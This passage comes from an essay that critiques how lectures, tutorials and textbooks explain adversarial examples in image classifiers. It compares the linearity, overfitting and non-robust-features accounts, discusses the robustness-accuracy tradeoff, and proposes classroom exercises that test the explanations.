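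Molnar's chapter has a similar mismatch. Molnar attributes adversarial examples to linearity without qualification, then describes an attack that trains a substitute network and uses its adversarial examples against another model. Molnar notes that this works even on decision trees. The dot-product argument does not describe a decision tree, which compares single pixels with thresholds, so its output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the thresholds. Molnar also describes an attack that changes only one pixel, but the dot-product argument depends on many small contributions adding up. With a weight of 0.05, moving one pixel from black to white shifts a linear output by only 0.05, so for the attack to work, the network must respond unusually steeply to that pixel. Molnar had expected adversarial examples to be specific to one network design and reports that they are not, but does not explain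 why.

Levine spent more time on causes than anyone else in the sample except the MIT group, and gave three reasons to reject overfitting as the explanation: different models share adversarial examples, simple linear models have them too, and the decision boundaries near them do not look highly nonlinear. The argument from linear models is weaker than it looks, because Tanay and Griffin had made a linear classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples by letting it overfit.

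Levine then presented the MIT paper as another way to state the linear account, writing that adversarial examples are "features of your learning algorithm", whereas Ilyas and colleagues meant features of the data. In Levine's summary of their idea, networks use adversarial directions because these help them get the right answer "on the training data". But a pattern that helped only on the training data would be overfitting, which Levine had just rejected. The important 2019 result was that the patterns help on photographs the network has never seen.

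Hamm and Mehra took their explanation from Ford and colleagues, who had related adversarial examples to ordinary errors in noise. They drew the model's boundary slightly away from the true one and placed the adversarial examples in the gap. Later in the tutorial they distinguished altered pictures that still look like something from the data from those that the perturbation makes unlike anything in the data. They wrote that the first type is a generalisation problem but that "typical" adversarial examples belong to the second. By their own account, their first explanation does not cover the typical case.

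### Inputs unlike the training data

Molnar, Levine, and Hamm and Mehra all suggest that a perturbation pushes the image outside the distribution of the training data, where the model is unreliable. A primer on AI safety from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly says that machine-learning systems in general fail on inputs "meaningfully different" from their training data, and that people cannot always tell which inputs will be different for the model.

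This is a reasonable warning to someone about to use such a system, but it does little to explain adversarial examples. Random noise also turns a photograph into something the training set did not contain, yet noise the size of an adversarial perturbation rarely changes the model's answer. Inputs can also cause errors without leaving the training distribution, as they did in Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with two spheres. Students still need to know why changing an input in a few directions, out of thousands, is so harmful.

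### Courses that name no cause

Chan ended the Purdue lecture by calling adversarial attack "a universal phenomenon for any classifier" and adding that there is nothing too magical about it. Chan's definition of an attack sets no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the claim is trivially true of any classifier that uses more than one label, because a large enough change can turn any input into an input of another class. The claim is false if only small perturbations are allowed, since a classifier can resist them on Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white images.

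Yu stated the puzzle better in the Waterloo slides, with the lines "Existence is not surprising" and "Ubiquity is". A classifier that gives more than one answer must have a boundary somewhere, and inputs right beside it are easy to push across. The puzzle is why nearly every photograph lies so close to a boundary. Yu's next line is about how to find adversarial examples, and the lecture moves on to attacks. Yu had already given a reason, that the classifier is not smooth enough, but this nearly restates the problem, because a smooth classifier is one whose output changes little when the input changes little.

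The Pennsylvania lecturer listed the 2014 linearity paper as one of two key publications but used it only for its attack. One slide shows an image with a differently labelled point within the budget, and marks it "bug!". In software verification, a bug is any violation of the required behaviour, whatever its cause. The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* is about the cause, so it doesn't contradict the slide, though a student who saw both might think it does.

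Inkawhich's tutorial is the clearest example of teaching an attack without explaining why adversarial examples exist. Students load a digit classifier, write FGSM in a few lines and run it at seven values of ε, which takes about two and a half minutes. Accuracy falls from 98.73% on clean digits to 90.59% at ε = 0.1 and 16.54% at ε = 0.3. Inkawhich calls the attack "remarkably powerful, and yet intuitive" and says that it exploits gradients, which networks use to learn. This could easily lead a student to conclude that gradients are the weakness, even though FGSM does much less harm to adversarially trained networks, which also have gradients.

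Coding tutorials understandably concentrate on code, but most of the newest university material in the sample is also mainly about attacks and defences. A student could finish several of these lectures knowing how to fool a network without having learned why the attacks work. In his reading list *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi at least makes clear that the theory is tentative, describing part of the literature as "stabs at general explanations".

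### What the materials say about accuracy

The four teachers who mention a loss of accuracy mostly describe it as the usual result, which the evidence supports. Sharan's slides are the most informative because they show an exception, a small gain on MNIST, as well as the loss on CIFAR-10. A student who sees both is less likely to think the loss always happens. Sharan didn't explain the difference, which is probably because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, as Schmidt and colleagues argued.

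Hamm and Mehra went further and stated that there is a tradeoff. They cited the 2018 comparison of 18 ImageNet models, in which the more accurate ones were easier to fool. This sits awkwardly with their own explanation. If adversarial examples come from ordinary errors, a model with fewer errors should be harder to fool. They also showed a formula from the paper that introduced TRADES:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

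Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong under some perturbation within the budget. Robust error is the sum of the two. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey, it is 24.72%, with 6.40% natural error and 18.32% boundary error. The formula helps in designing a training method because it separates two things to reduce. But it holds for every classifier by definition, so it cannot show that reducing one part increases the other.

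Inkawhich uses the word "tradeoff" for the attacker's choice between doing more damage and staying hard to notice. In autumn 2019, Arulraj presented adversarial training as both the most successful defence and a form of regularisation, with no mention in the slides of any loss of accuracy. By then Goodfellow, whose lecture the slides were based on, had warned that the strongest defences tend to reduce accuracy on clean images.

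### How explanations spread

Arulraj credited the Georgia Tech slides to a lecture by Goodfellow but made an error in copying them. Goodfellow's pair of drawings contrasted overfitting with excessive linearity, but in Arulraj's version both are titled as overfitting. The next slide is still about networks being piecewise linear, but nothing on the slides now marks the change of argument. Anyone who studied from them could conclude that overfitting explains adversarial examples, which is the explanation Goodfellow was rejecting.

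Levine also credited Goodfellow for the slides on overfitting and linearity. Slides from the University of Toronto repeat Levine's list of facts almost word for word, including the remark that "It's not just for gibbons", and then use the same headings on overfitting. Paschali's slide on linearity and a post on a student forum share a whole sentence about models "linearly extrapolating pixel values to unreasonable levels", though it is unclear which came first. eCampusOntario's open textbook page *Why Are We Interested in Adversarial Examples?* repeats Molnar's opening passage nearly verbatim, but that passage is about why attacks matter, not what causes them.

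Mądry and Kolter's 2018 tutorial has spread at least as widely. Eight of the 40 Pennsylvania slides credit it, and Sharan, Paschali, and Hamm and Mehra all borrowed from it. The tutorial concentrated on defences and on how to compute attacks. It did not compare causes, so lecturers who built on it had no comparison to copy, which may partly explain why so many of these lectures skip the question.

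The theory of fragile patterns has spread mainly through the group that proposed it. Santurkar and Tsipras, who wrote the MIT exercises, also co-wrote the 2019 paper, and the works they list as the basis for the exercises all come from Mądry's group. In the abstract for the tutorial, *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment* (Santurkar, 2020), Santurkar wrote that models' brittleness "can be largely attributed" to their solving tasks differently from people. MIT's OpenCourseWare site now offers the tutorial recording with a course dated fall 2025. MIT course notes also list the group's blog and the 2018 tutorial as further reading.

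Some teaching materials word the claim more carefully than others. Santurkar and Tsipras conclude that adversarial examples do not correspond "just" to meaningless sensitivities, which leaves room for some that do. Mądry writes "It is all about features" in his slides for a lecture of the same title. An outline of the lecture on the course directory Class Central ends with "Adversarial examples arise from non-robust features in the data". Ilyas and colleagues had weakened "arise from" to "can arise from" in the published version of their paper, but the stronger wording still circulates.

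### A student's question

*Adversarial Examples and the Linearity Hypothesis*, the post that shares a sentence with Paschali's slides, appeared on the forum of fast.ai, an online deep-learning course. The writer had understood from the 2014 paper that excessive linearity makes networks vulnerable, but then found DeepMind research in which adversarial training made networks behave *more* linearly. The writer called these "two contradictory understandings of the same phenomenon" and asked whether anyone had tested one against the other.

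Someone who knows only the 2014 explanation cannot answer this. In the slides, Paschali even recommends the opposite of what DeepMind found, presenting label smoothing (training a network to be less than fully confident) as a defence because it makes the network "more non-linear".

The apparent contradiction comes from confusing linearity with steepness. The dot-product argument is about steepness, and adversarial training makes the loss both more linear and less steep.

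Yu set a problem that makes the same point with a model that is linear throughout. In linear regression, the model predicts a list of targets y from a table of data X by giving each column, or feature, a weight. The prediction errors are the vector r = Xw − y. Suppose that an attacker may add to each feature's column any vector with an L2 norm of up to λ. A change zⱼ to column j adds wⱼzⱼ to the errors. The attacker does most damage by pointing every wⱼzⱼ in the direction of r, so the largest possible error is

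‖Xw − y‖ + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

The model is therefore robust only if the absolute values of its weights have a small sum. Reducing this sum makes the model less steep, but it is still linear.

This answers the forum question but doesn't explain why ordinary training makes networks steep. The other explanations disagree about the reason.

### Exercises that test the explanations

Santurkar and Tsipras turned the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues into an exercise that runs in minutes. Students train a linear classifier to tell aeroplanes from cats in CIFAR-10 and attack it with PGD, using an L2 budget of 1 (about 4.6 levels out of 255 per pixel value if spread evenly). They keep only the images that fool the classifier and label them with its wrong answers, so aeroplanes are labelled "cat" and cats "aeroplane". Before training a new classifier on these images, they guess how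 well a person who learned from the same images would classify ordinary pictures. The person would get everything wrong, but the new classifier gets more than 70% right, according to the notebook.

Two lines of the code need correcting first. The cell meant to display the new classifier's predictions calls the original classifier, so the display would look convincing even if the retraining had failed. An earlier line prints the percentage of images the model still classifies correctly, but labels it as the percentage that fool the model.

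The result refutes the idea that the perturbations are meaningless, but with a linear classifier it does not distinguish between the features theory and the linearity hypothesis. The strongest perturbation of a linear classifier points along its weights w for every image. Every aeroplane relabelled "cat" therefore has the same faint pattern added to it, and every cat relabelled "aeroplane" has it subtracted. The original classifier also assigns the new label to every image in the set, because the students kept only the images that fooled it. A close copy of that classifier would therefore fit the new labels perfectly and do well on ordinary pictures. The same experiment with deep networks is more informative, especially when the second network has a different design.

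A class could add a control by training the original classifier on random labels. With 2,000 images and 3,072 pixel values per image, a linear classifier can usually fit random labels exactly. The perturbations would then contain only what that classifier had memorised, and a new classifier trained on them should score about 50% on ordinary pictures. This would show students why accuracy on new images is the crucial measurement, an issue Wallace had raised in 2019 using random points.

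Nakkiran's black and white squares make a good second exercise because students can generate the images themselves. One network trains on correct labels and another on data with one label in ten wrong, until it has memorised them. Students then attack both with changes of 0.01 per pixel. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Squares, correct labels | Squares, one label in ten wrong | Relabelled cats and aeroplanes |
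|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity, if near-linear parts and many inputs are enough | Fragile | Fragile | Above 50% for a linear classifier |
| High-dimensional geometry | Robust if there are no errors on new images | Possibly fragile, if there are some errors | No clear prediction |
| Fragile patterns in the data | Robust | Robust | Well above 50% |
| Bugs from overfitting | Robust | Fragile | Well below 50% |
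| Result | Robust | Fragile | Above 70% |

Geometry is the only row that might fit all three results, partly because it predicts so little. Overfitting explains the squares but not the photographs, and the reverse is true of fragile patterns. Students who do only one exercise will probably come away believing one explanation. If they also save the network after each pass through the mislabelled squares, they can check whether it becomes fragile as it memorises the wrong labels, as Nakkiran observed.

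A small change to the squares would also illustrate the features theory and the tradeoff. The overall colour would match the label in 90% of the images, and a faint checkerboard, 0.02 lighter or darker per pixel, would match it in all of them. The checkerboard is nearly invisible under noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, but a network can easily detect it across 3,072 pixel values. A classifier that uses only the colour is 90% accurate and resists small perturbations. A more accurate classifier has to use the checkerboard, which an attacker can reverse by changing each pixel by 0.04. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies with p = 0.9, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered images can be at most 0.01 × 0.9/0.1 = 9% accurate under that attack. If the colour matched the label in every image, a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust without using the checkerboard.
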